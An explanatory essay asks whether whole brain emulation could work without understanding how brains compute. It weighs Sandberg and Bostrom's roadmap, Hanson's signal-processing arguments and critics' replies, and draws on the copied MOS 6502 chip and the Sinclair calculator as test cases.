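# Whether whole brain emulation can succeed without understanding how brains compute

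## What is whole brain emulation, and what could "without understanding" mean?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model and run the model. If the model is faithful enough, it would behave as that brain would have. Popular writers call this "uploading". Nobody has done it yet, even for a worm with about 300 neurons.

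Most discussion of the idea goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap based on a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They proposed that builders would have to know the brain's parts and how each behaves, but would need to understand little about how the whole produces thought. Critics reply that without this understanding, nobody could choose the right parts to model, set their parameters or repair a faulty emulation. Both sides use the word "understanding", which can mean several different things.

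### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling that collects input on branching fibres called dendrites. When the input pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire.

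The size of this effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with use. Lasting changes in strength are called plasticity and are the basis of learning and memory. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, alter how neurons or whole circuits respond, often without changing the wiring. Dopamine is one example. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them.

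The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, compared with about 70 million for a mouse and 140,000 for a fruit fly. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, about 16 billion of the human neurons are in the cerebral cortex, and the brain also has some 84 billion cells that are not neurons. Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the 86 billion figure comes from four male brains, which support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later study of five elderly women gave 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the later study, still defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The difference does not affect the argument over emulation. The connections are a bigger problem, numbering more than 100 trillion according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should)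 consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

### Scanning, modelling and running

Whole brain emulation has three stages, beginning with a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians would fix the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice. Participants at the Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest axons, and the necks of the tiny spines that carry many synapses, can measure 50 nanometres or less.

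The next step is to turn the images into a model. Software aligns the slices, traces each neuron from one slice to the next, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. It then has to assign values to the neurons and synapses, such as how strong a synapse is or how fast a neuron recovers after a spike. Sandberg and Bostrom pictured the result as an inventory database in which every simulated part matches a real one. The database is static, so the modeller adds update rules, which specify how the state of each neuron or synapse changes from moment to moment and over hours or days.

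Running the model takes memory, processors, a simulated body and possibly a simulated environment for the body to act in.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier step, which is to record the brain while it is alive. Electron microscopes show shape and wiring but very little of the chemistry that helps determine how strongly a synapse acts. Recordings of living neurons help fill in these synaptic strengths and are later used to test the model.

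Progress across the stages is uneven. As of late 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues listed complete connectomes for about ten worms and for the brains of one female and one male fruit fly. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain tissue covered only one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons, but crude simulations at human scale are already possible. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and used some 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of a researcher's own head. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation was not a copy of that researcher's brain. It also had only 600 synapses per neuron on average, a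 fifth to a tenth of the real number.

### Emulation and simulation

The definition of emulation comes from computing, where an emulator lets one computer run another's software by reproducing how the other machine works inside. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

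Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the gap with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine how the writer's brain works, so systems with very different inner workings could produce the same text.

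There is a formal version. Take a system S with a state x(t), which for a brain might be every neuron's voltage and every synapse's strength at time t. A rule f turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, and a rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model T has its own state X and its own rules F and G. T simulates S if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance, with the two states staying close together. T emulates S if, in addition, F = f up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Call the relabelling φ. Then the condition is

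φ(f(I, x)) = F(I, φ(x))

Under this condition, translating the brain's state into the model's terms and then running the model for one step gives the same result as letting the brain take the step and then translating. This rules out models that give the right answers only because someone tuned the output stage, G, until the answers looked right.

A brain model could not meet this standard if it were applied strictly. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states diverge until they are unrelated, and even a system of three neurons can be chaotic. No scan is perfect, so the model's state would eventually drift away from the original's. But brains are also noisy. If a person could live today again from this morning with slightly different noise, the details would differ, but it would still be recognisably that person's day. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard,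 in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that nobody could tell the model's course from one the original might have taken. The emulation would have to stay within the range of things you might say, but it would not have to predict which word you will say at noon.

The definition leaves open what counts as "some suitable level of description". An emulation must have all the relevant properties of the original, and someone has to decide which ones are relevant. Schons would require at least the wiring, certain cells that are not neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, realistic neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all of them. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute in an interview that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

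### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible targets in a ladder.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A full three-dimensional scan of a brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has an entry |
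| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a good range of brain-like activity, such as sleep and waking states |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social-role emulation | A model that can fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, outsiders who know the person cannot tell the difference |
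| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal-identity emulation | A model that really is a continuation of the original person |

The first three entries are data, and nobody counts them as emulations. Consciousness and personal identity (6b and 6c) raise philosophical problems that more neuroscience would not obviously settle, and the roadmap's analysis stops at level 5. Level 6a is awkward because it tests only outward performance, so a very good imitation, such as a more capable version of the diary model, might pass without being an emulation.

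The dispute over understanding is therefore about levels 3 to 5. The step from 4 to 5 is important because whole brain emulation in the full sense means emulating a particular brain, which is level 5. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will almost certainly have to pool data from many animals or people to get enough. A generic model would answer a good part of the question about understanding, but it would not show that copying a person is possible.

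### What there is to understand

Component knowledge is knowing what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each responds to its inputs. Algorithmic understanding is knowing what a circuit computes, by what method and why, well enough to rebuild the function in another form. Sandberg and Bostrom made nearly the same distinction between "detail knowledge" and "functional understanding", and held that the two are logically separate.

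The neuroscientist David Marr had drawn a finer version of it thirty years earlier. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he complained that his colleagues had learned much about single neurons but "deceivingly little" about the meaning of the circuits they form. With Tomaso Poggio, he proposed studying the nervous system at four nearly independent levels, which Marr's later book *Vision* reduced to three. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The hardware level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The transform can be defined mathematically without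 reference to any machine, and a digital computer and an arrangement of lasers and photographic plates carry it out by different algorithms.

Component knowledge belongs to Marr's hardware level, and algorithmic understanding belongs to the two levels above it. Marr stressed that the levels are only loosely connected because he wanted neuroscientists to stop expecting the study of neurons to explain vision. Someone who hopes to copy a brain can instead conclude from this loose connection that reproducing the hardware might also reproduce the upper levels, even if no one can explain them.

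A pocket calculator shows that someone can have one kind of knowledge without the other. The Sinclair Scientific of 1974 computed sines and logarithms with a chip that had room for only 320 instructions, and for decades outsiders did not know how it did so. The engineer Ken Shirriff, in *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack*, worked from a photograph of the bare chip. A transistor at a given spot in the program memory means 0 and a missing transistor means 1, so he could read the program from the photograph and run it in a simulator. To do this he needed to know what each instruction does to the registers, the chip's few storage slots, but not how the calculator finds a sine.

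He worked that out too, but it was a separate job. The program starts with an arrow of length one and turns it by a thousandth of a radian again and again until it reaches the angle requested:

C = C − S/1000,  S = S + C/1000

C and S end up as the cosine and sine. Dividing by 1000 takes the chip almost no work, since it only has to shift the digits three places. Someone who could run the program without noticing that it computes sines and cosines would have component knowledge but no algorithmic understanding. A mathematician who has never seen the chip has algorithmic understanding without component knowledge. She knows what a sine is and could program a better calculator by another method, but it would not be a copy of the Sinclair. The Sinclair takes 1 minute 48 seconds to find the angle whose cosine is 0.0005, then wrongly answers 0. A program that runs the chip's own instructions gives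 the same wrong answer, while the mathematician's program gives the right one.

The example proves only that one is possible without the other. Shirriff already knew this family of chips well, having written a simulator for a related calculator. Engineers had also designed the chips' parts to behave in simple and fixed ways, which we can't assume of neurons.

One way of rebuilding a function fits neither description neatly. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, added learning and evolution to Marr's list, above computation. He noted that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can build a machine that learns to do so too, without knowing which algorithm the machine ends up using. So a team might use a learning principle from the brain and understand the learning at the algorithmic level, but not the circuits it produces.

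Another kind of knowledge concerns what distinguishes one person's brain from everyone else's. Neuroscientists with a complete theory of how human brains store memories would still know nothing about Anna's tenth birthday. A scan of Anna's brain might capture her memory of it in the strengths of certain synapses, in a form that a running copy could use but no scientist could read. In the calculator example, this corresponds to the number somebody has just keyed in, since two calculators from the same production line share a program and differ in what their registers hold. To emulate an individual, it is enough to have such data and put it in the right place. It is uncertain how detailed the data must be. John Fiala, a participant in the Oxford workshop, thought that capturing an individual would take at least a model of spiking neurons and their changing synapses. Others there also wanted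 to include the ion channels and chemical concentrations in each cell.

"Without understanding", then, means without algorithmic understanding. It cannot sensibly mean without component knowledge, because a model would not run without an account of how neurons respond. The lack of understanding is also a matter of degree, since even Sandberg and Bostrom granted that builders would need some functional understanding to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

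### Why the answer matters

The same knowledge could also help build neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without reproducing any particular brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared this route to human-level AI with whole brain emulation and with writing the algorithms from scratch. He argued that neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding, while emulation needs more understanding of details. A model of a generic human brain falls somewhere between the two. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* uses a looser definition that covers any AI with most of its functions copied from the human brain, whether or not its makers understand them. Under that definition, a generic brain model would count as neuromorphic AI even if its builders didn't understand it. Eth's narrower definition makes it more interesting to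 ask whether neuromorphic AI or emulation would come first.

If emulation requires algorithmic understanding, someone will have that understanding before the first emulation runs and could use it to build neuromorphic AI. This would require no scan of a particular person and probably much less computing power. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that emulation efforts would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. He also thought neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three routes. As Eth recounts the argument, a neuromorphic system would be messier than a designed one, and so harder to align with chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that a copy of a decent person would have. If understanding the brain's components is enough, a team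 could in principle run an emulation before anyone understood how the brain computes, and AI developers would have less to borrow.

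## Why do proponents think a brain can be copied with little theory?

Sandberg and Bostrom made the best-known case for copying a brain without much theory in a part of their roadmap headed "Little need for whole-system understanding". They argued that a complete brain database and the right update rules would be enough. The rules are local, so each part's next state depends only on its present state and whatever acts on it directly. If the database and the rules are right, the brain's larger behaviour will emerge when the model runs, even if no one can explain it.

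Proponents give the example of neurons firing in rhythm, which may help the brain bind separate features into a single concept. People building an emulation would not need to know this theory or whether it is true. If the rhythms come from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those properties will reproduce the rhythms and any binding they cause.

### Copying three neurons

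A network of three model neurons is small enough to copy by hand. Call them A, B and C. At each step, a neuron fires if its total input from the previous step is at least 1, and otherwise it stays silent. A receives a constant input of 1.5 from outside the network, and whenever C fires, it takes 1 away from A's input. When A fires, it gives B an input of 1.2, and when B fires, it gives C an input of 1.2. Writing 1 for firing and 0 for silence, the rules are:

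A fires next if 1.5 − C ≥ 1,  B fires next if 1.2 × A ≥ 1,  C fires next if 1.2 × B ≥ 1

Suppose the scan catches the network with A firing and the other two silent. Stepping the rules forward gives this:

| Step | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At step 3, for instance, A goes silent because C fired at step 2 and cut A's input to 0.5. By step 6 the network has returned to its starting state, and the cycle repeats.

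The copyist has reproduced the pattern without learning what it is for. The same rules and numbers could make three stretches of muscle contract one after another in a swimming animal, sending a wave down its body, or make a digital circuit count to six.

The same argument works for networks of more than three neurons, because a network's next state is just a list of what each neuron does next. If every local rule and the starting state are right, the copy matches the original after one step. It then begins the second step from the right state, so it matches again, and so on at every later step. For a real brain, with its noise and chaos, the match would only have to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard.

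The copy can also still work despite some mistakes. If the copyist records C's effect on A as −0.6 instead of −1, A's input falls to 0.9 when C fires, still below the threshold, so the pattern doesn't change. But if the copyist records −0.4, A's input never drops below 1.1, so all three neurons are firing by step 2 and never stop.

Leaving something out can make a model just as wrong. Suppose a hormone lowers A's constant input from 1.5 to 0.8 when the animal rests. The real circuit would stop firing within three steps, but a model based only on measurements of the wiring and the threshold would keep swimming.

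### What has to be true of a real brain

To get from three neurons to a whole brain, Sandberg and Bostrom made several assumptions, which they listed openly:

- Computability: a computer can calculate everything in the brain's activity that affects behaviour.
- Non-organicism: builders need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but do not need a total understanding of the brain.
- Scale separation: at some scale between atoms and the whole brain, builders can model the parts accurately and leave out everything finer.
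- Component tractability: researchers can understand the parts at that scale well enough to simulate them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that someone could really build can run the model.
- Brain-centredness: builders need to simulate only the brain and some parts of the body.

Computability and simulation tractability concern whether a machine could run the copy, not how much its builders must know. Someone can therefore accept both and still think that copying a brain without understanding it will fail. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes this position in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He is fairly optimistic about emulation, but only after people have worked out how the brain works.

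If non-organicism is true, builders would not need a theory of the brain to copy one. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, called it a key assumption of the approach and described the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, explains the assumption's appeal by pointing out that Sandberg once put the chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 at 50%, while even the most optimistic people would not expect anything near a full understanding of the brain by then.

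As worded, though, nonorganicism is only the weak claim that builders don't need *total* understanding of the brain. Someone who thought they had to understand half of its algorithms could accept that. The stronger claim, that understanding the parts and their interactions is enough, depends mainly on two assumptions, scale separation and component tractability. Mandelbaum's own doubts start with those assumptions, because he asks which of the brain's properties are relevant. He thinks the job is extremely difficult but feasible if the wiring is enough, but he finds the route much less clear if finer chemical details also matter.

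According to Sandberg and Bostrom, builders need far less theory if they model the brain at a finer scale. A modeller who replaces a whole brain area with one block of code has to know what that area computes, while one who simulates every molecule needs mostly basic mechanics, which physicists already understand well. But simulating every molecule takes far more data and computing power, possibly more than anyone could ever supply. The Oxford workshop's consensus was for an intermediate scale, from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Builders working at that scale would need to know a lot of cell biology, but not what each circuit is for.

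### Hanson's argument from signal processing

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for many years that it will be feasible to model the brain's parts. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined scientists learning to identify small units of the brain, perhaps synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited number of internal states and ways of interacting. He thought a good enough model of each unit must exist, "though it may be hard to find", because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states are stable against small disturbances. But he expected that near misses could be harmful. A model that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, he wrote, would probably go crazy or attempt suicide.

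In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulated people, or "ems", Hanson (2016) gave a reason to think that people can find a good model of the brain if one exists. He argued that evolution shaped brains to turn incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes of state, robustly and efficiently. To be robust, a signal processor has to keep the physical variables that carry signals well isolated from the far more numerous ones that don't. Otherwise, irrelevant changes in the tissue would corrupt the signals. So the variables that matter should be few and fairly separate from the rest, and spikes are especially easy to pick out.

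Hanson then argued that brain cells are small and have limited complexity, especially in the parts that handle signals, so researchers should eventually understand how each kind of cell processes signals. He reasoned that because the brain's signal processing is the sum of its cells' signal processing, anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the brain, at a proportionally larger cost.

"Sum" here has to mean all the cells running together, including every influence between them. Simple addition would leave out those influences, and the three neurons above produce their rhythm only by acting on one another. Read that way, the last step uses the same reasoning as the three-neuron example and is sound. The step from evolution to a small set of isolated variables is more doubtful.

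Hanson had defended that step in 2011 against the writer Timothy Lee. *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (Lee, 2011) compared the brain to the weather. Forecasters have to guess which details to leave out, their guesses are never perfect, and small errors grow into large ones. Hanson answered in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that brains, unlike the weather, are signal processors that evolved under strong pressure to keep their signals separate from everything else.

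He pointed out that some 200,000 people already had artificial ears, which do much of a natural ear's job without simulating its physics in detail. He also noted that brains keep working fairly well after a blow to the head, or when flooded with drugs designed to interfere with neurotransmitters.

The artificial ears are weaker evidence than they look. Lee points out in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that nobody made them by scanning an ear and copying it. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they built a different device to do the same job. The ears suggest that only a few of the organ's variables matter to the brain. But the engineers knew which ones because they knew what an ear is for, and nobody knows that about most brain circuits.

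The effects of blows and drugs show that a living brain can tolerate some kinds of disturbance, but they don't show which variables a modeller could safely leave out. A modelling error might also be unlike anything brains have evolved to withstand. James Miller, who used the same argument from robustness in *Singularity Rising* (2012), conceded that moving a brain to a machine might introduce changes that evolution never had a chance to protect us against, and that these could leave the brain unable to function.

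Hanson also set a lower standard than a faithful copy of a person. He wanted machines that could replace human workers across most of the economy, and he thought the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be "plenty sufficient" for that. An emulation of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills, would have to be more accurate.

The physicist Richard Jones similarly objected that chips keep their digital signals separate from the underlying physics because engineers designed them that way, and nobody designed the brain. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson answered that evolution also designs, and that its designs are modular. Bodies have separate organs, cells have separate parts for separate jobs, and one main type of muscle serves many purposes. Biologists understand these systems, and have replaced some of them, without tracking every molecule. This is a fair answer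 to the claim that biology has no usable layers. But physiologists knew what blood and muscle do before anyone built a substitute, so those successes, like the artificial ears, depended partly on knowing what the original does.

Lee thought Hanson had in effect changed his position. He argued that finding the brain's "key internal signal dimensions" already means understanding in some detail how the brain works. Hanson replied that he needed only "decent models of each cell type as a signal processor". These requirements differ, because an experimenter can test whether a variable matters to a cell without knowing what the cell is for. She can hold the inputs steady, change the variable and see whether the output changes. However, she has to think of testing that variable and watch the right output for long enough.

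### Porting software and running unreadable programs

Hanson's favourite comparison for brain emulation is moving software from an old computer to a new one. In an interview with John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he described two ways to do this. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or she can write an emulator of the old computer and run the program on it unchanged, without needing to understand the program. Hanson saw most AI research as the first way and brain emulation as the second.

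Hanson calls the second way "porting", by which he means emulation. The term has caused some confusion because, as Lee noted, programmers normally use it for modifying a program to suit a new machine, which they can do only if they understand the software in some detail.

You can also run a compiled program without understanding it. Suppose someone gives you a program that factors very large numbers, as raw machine instructions without the names and comments that made the original code readable. Working out its method might take months, and you might fail, but you could run it immediately on any processor that carries out each instruction correctly. The person who read the Sinclair calculator's program off a photograph could likewise have had a working calculator without figuring out how the program worked.

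Byrnes suggests that the code for a brain emulation built without understanding might be an immense list, with entries stating that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. An emulation built with understanding would look more like an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and variables with names like "value function". Only the data from one person's life would be illegible.

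In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicted that complex brains would remain poorly understood even after emulations had taken over most jobs, so nobody could usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. When Horgan asked how engineers could emulate something that scientists can't explain, Hanson said that explanation is a matter of degree. Builders need to know how each type of cell processes signals, he said, but not why that works at higher levels of organisation.

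The software comparison also shows how much knowledge the builders need. Miller used the example of an emulator for old Atari games, which can run any game without its user understanding how the game works. He suggested that someone "ignorant of most of the brain's biochemistry" might likewise upload a brain. But the emulator's programmer had to know exactly how the console responds to every instruction. If the brain's memories and skills correspond to the games, its biochemistry corresponds to the console, which is the part the builder has to understand.

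Lee's main objection concerns where that knowledge comes from. Engineers build computers to a specification, which sets out which aspects an emulator must reproduce and which it can ignore. For example, voltages inside a chip can vary within limits without changing a single bit. The brain has no specification, so anyone copying it would have to write one from experiments. Lee concluded that a working copy would never be possible. That conclusion is too strong, because the lack of a specification doesn't mean one can't be written, and Hanson's argument gives some reason to hope that it would be short. But the comparison with software doesn't help determine what it should contain.

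### How much understanding proponents concede

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", since theory has to guide the choice of data and the testing of the model.

In theory, a project could collect every detail of the brain without learning anything about function. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a real project to end with full knowledge of the details and a broad understanding of many low-level phenomena, but "still far below a full understanding of the top level phenomena". They imagined a cycle in which researchers use limited emulations to decide what to measure next, and the new measurements improve both the theory and the next emulation.

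"Some" understanding could still fall far short of a full one. Sandberg and Bostrom thought little was needed, while critics think those two jobs would take a great deal. Randal Koene, who coined the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, has moved towards the critics' view. Earlier, in *The Transhumanist Reader*, he had called emulation "the most conservative approach" to moving a mind onto a machine, since people who knew more about how brains produce minds might find better approaches.

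The copying argument is valid if component knowledge is complete. A model that includes every relevant part and every way the parts affect one another, with the right rule for each, will do what the brain does, even if its builders don't know why. Hanson argues that scientists can complete this knowledge in the long run. In *The Age of Em*, he allowed them up to a millennium to understand in detail how brain cells handle signals. They might well work out the brain's algorithms in that time too, so his argument doesn't settle whether they could complete the component knowledge without knowing the algorithms. The copyist of the three-neuron circuit could have measured the hormone's effect on A without knowing that the circuit drives swimming. But she would first have had to think of looking for a hormone, and someone who knew that the circuit drives swimming would have expected something to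 switch it off.

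## Has anything complex been copied and run before it was understood?

If the copying argument is right, it should hold for things other than brains. Engineers have copied a microprocessor part by part and run the copy. Biologists have built a living bacterium with many genes whose functions they didn't know, though using DNA and living cells made their job easier.

### Copying the MOS 6502

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's home games console. The programmer Russ Cox notes in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* that the original paper designs are long gone. In 2009, Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman started a project called Visual6502 to recover the circuit from the chip itself.

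*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports that the team removed the chips' casings with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the bare silicon through microscopes. The 72 pictures totalled 342 million pixels. According to NESdev Wiki's *Photos of MOS 6502D*, the team then stripped off the upper layers, photographed the conducting regions underneath and lined up the two images. From these they drew a polygon for every shape in every layer, and James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, turned the polygons into a network of wires and transistors. The result was a list of 3,510 transistors and everything each one connects to, which is in effect the chip's connectome.

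The chip also contains a second kind of transistor, called a pull-up, which keeps a wire at a high voltage unless something else pulls it low. The team could not photograph the layer that marks the pull-ups, so they inferred 1,018 of them from the rest of the circuit. More than a fifth of the transistors in the copy therefore depend on the team's knowledge of how engineers design such chips.

To run the network, the team needed a rule for what a transistor does. They treated each one as a switch that joins two wires when a third wire, its gate, is at a high voltage. Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, sets out the procedure:

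1. When an input changes, the program finds all the wires that closed switches join to the affected wire, and treats them as a group.
2. If the group includes the ground connection, every wire in it goes low. If it includes the power supply or a pull-up instead, every wire goes high.
3. The new voltages open some switches and close others, so the program repeats the first two steps for the wires affected.
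4. When nothing changes any more, the chip has settled and the clock can move on. This takes between 10 and 18 rounds.

These rules contain nothing about instructions, numbers or games, yet the copy ran Atari games. Cox calls the simulator fairly generic and, as such things go, "trivial". According to NESdev Wiki's *6502*, a history of the project's simulators, the team first tried the copy inside a simulated Atari console, and the picture on the simulated screen helped them judge whether they had the circuit right.

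### Studying the copied chip as if it were a brain

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the copied chip to test the methods of neuroscience. "Unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level," Jonas said of the chip in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. They could therefore check the methods' results against how the chip is known to work. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. It keeps numbers in registers and does sums in an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

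Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, or more than 250 frames of video, and could record every transistor at every moment. Nobody played the games, because the simulation ran far too slowly and the team had not reconstructed the joystick circuits.

In their lesion study, Jonas and Kording jammed the chip's transistors "on" one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of the 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors", even though they belong to general-purpose parts such as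 adders. A different set of games would probably have given a different list.

Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate varies with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording showed five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness.

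To analyse the wiring around three registers, Jonas and Kording used an algorithm that sorts parts into types by their connections. It distinguished transistors that hold a stored bit from those that mostly invert a signal and those that control the registers' access to a shared set of wires. These transistors do have different roles, although the processor's 3,510 transistors are all physically of one type. But Jonas and Kording thought the sorting left them far from explaining how the processor works.

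"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. The method correctly detected that the chip's registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of sums. When the chip was running the game Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers.

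Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals with a few. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors during Space Invaders to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the line that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Those signals are important to how the chip works, but you couldn't tell from them that it is carrying out a list of instructions.

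The test put the methods at a disadvantage in some ways. Jonas and Kording recorded the games only as they started up, and they didn't control which instructions the chip was carrying out. They thought they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that a better theory would have helped, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Their study still shows that people can have a complete wiring diagram, a working copy and unlimited recordings without getting algorithmic understanding from standard methods, though it doesn't show that chips or brains are too complicated to understand.

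The chip was already well understood when it was copied. A small team had designed it, and programmers had known its instructions for decades. James and the Silvermans left most of that knowledge out of their model.

### Why it worked for a chip

Jonas and Kording noted that the simulation was possible partly because engineers already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. A transistor also always responds the same way, while neurons are noisy and far more complex. Each transistor has only three terminals, and the rule for one can be reused for all 3,510 transistors. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and each synapse has about as many types of protein.

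Copying parts saves a lot of work if the brain has a few kinds of parts arranged into many different circuits. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes suspects that the brain instead has about as many odd kinds of parts as kinds of circuits. He estimates that someone would have to understand a few thousand circuits at most, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify everything in the body. If he is right, measuring all the parts could take as much work as understanding all the circuits. Nobody has counted either, so this is a guess. For the 6502 chip, copying the parts clearly takes less work than understanding the circuits.

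The 6502's designers also made sure that "on" and "off" describe its transistors well enough for normal use. That description fails for some instructions that the chip accepts but its makers never supported. Ingo Korb ran a standard set of tests on a hardware version of the copied circuit, and it passed on every official instruction but failed on 16 unsupported ones. According to NESdev Wiki, these instructions make the real chip behave in an essentially analogue way, which a digital model can't be expected to match.

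Few people will miss those 16 instructions. But brains have no equivalent list of unsupported features. If a side effect of a neuron's chemistry helped an animal survive, the brain could have come to depend on it. Hanson's argument that signal processors must isolate their signals suggests there should not be too many such cases, but it doesn't help a modeller find them.

### Is copying at this level too slow?

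In 2026 Byrnes made a different objection, that emulation without understanding is impractical. If you simulate the individual transistors in a chip, he wrote, even the fastest modern computer can't run Pong, a simple arcade game from 1972, in real time.

Byrnes's evidence is in a note he added in December 2025 to *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. It comes from a 2011 Ars Technica article about a programmer's attempt to build a perfect emulator of the Super Nintendo games console. The article also mentions DICE, a program that emulates very old arcade machines. According to a passage from the article quoted in *The world of perfect video game emulation* (2011), DICE works "at the transistor level" and needs a 3 GHz processor to run Pong at about 5 to 10 frames per second. Byrnes limited his claim in the note to the computers of that time, but left out this limit in 2026.

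The claim is wrong about both what DICE simulates and how fast it runs. Pong had no processor and consisted of many small logic chips wired together. Wojtowicz explains that DICE simulates it at the level of those logic components, not transistors. DICE is also no longer too slow. Wojtowicz reported in 2015 that a 3 GHz PC could run Pong in DICE at close to real time. Libretro's *DICE*, the documentation for a current version, lists Pong among its games, gives a typical rate of 60 frames per second and describes the hardware requirements as "minimal".

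Boing Boing's *Circuit level simulation of 1972 arcade game Pong* (2021) presents a version that people can play in a web browser. To make it fast enough, someone removed the horizontal counters and the analogue timers from the simulated circuit. This required some understanding of the circuit, because you have to know what a counter does before you can safely remove it.

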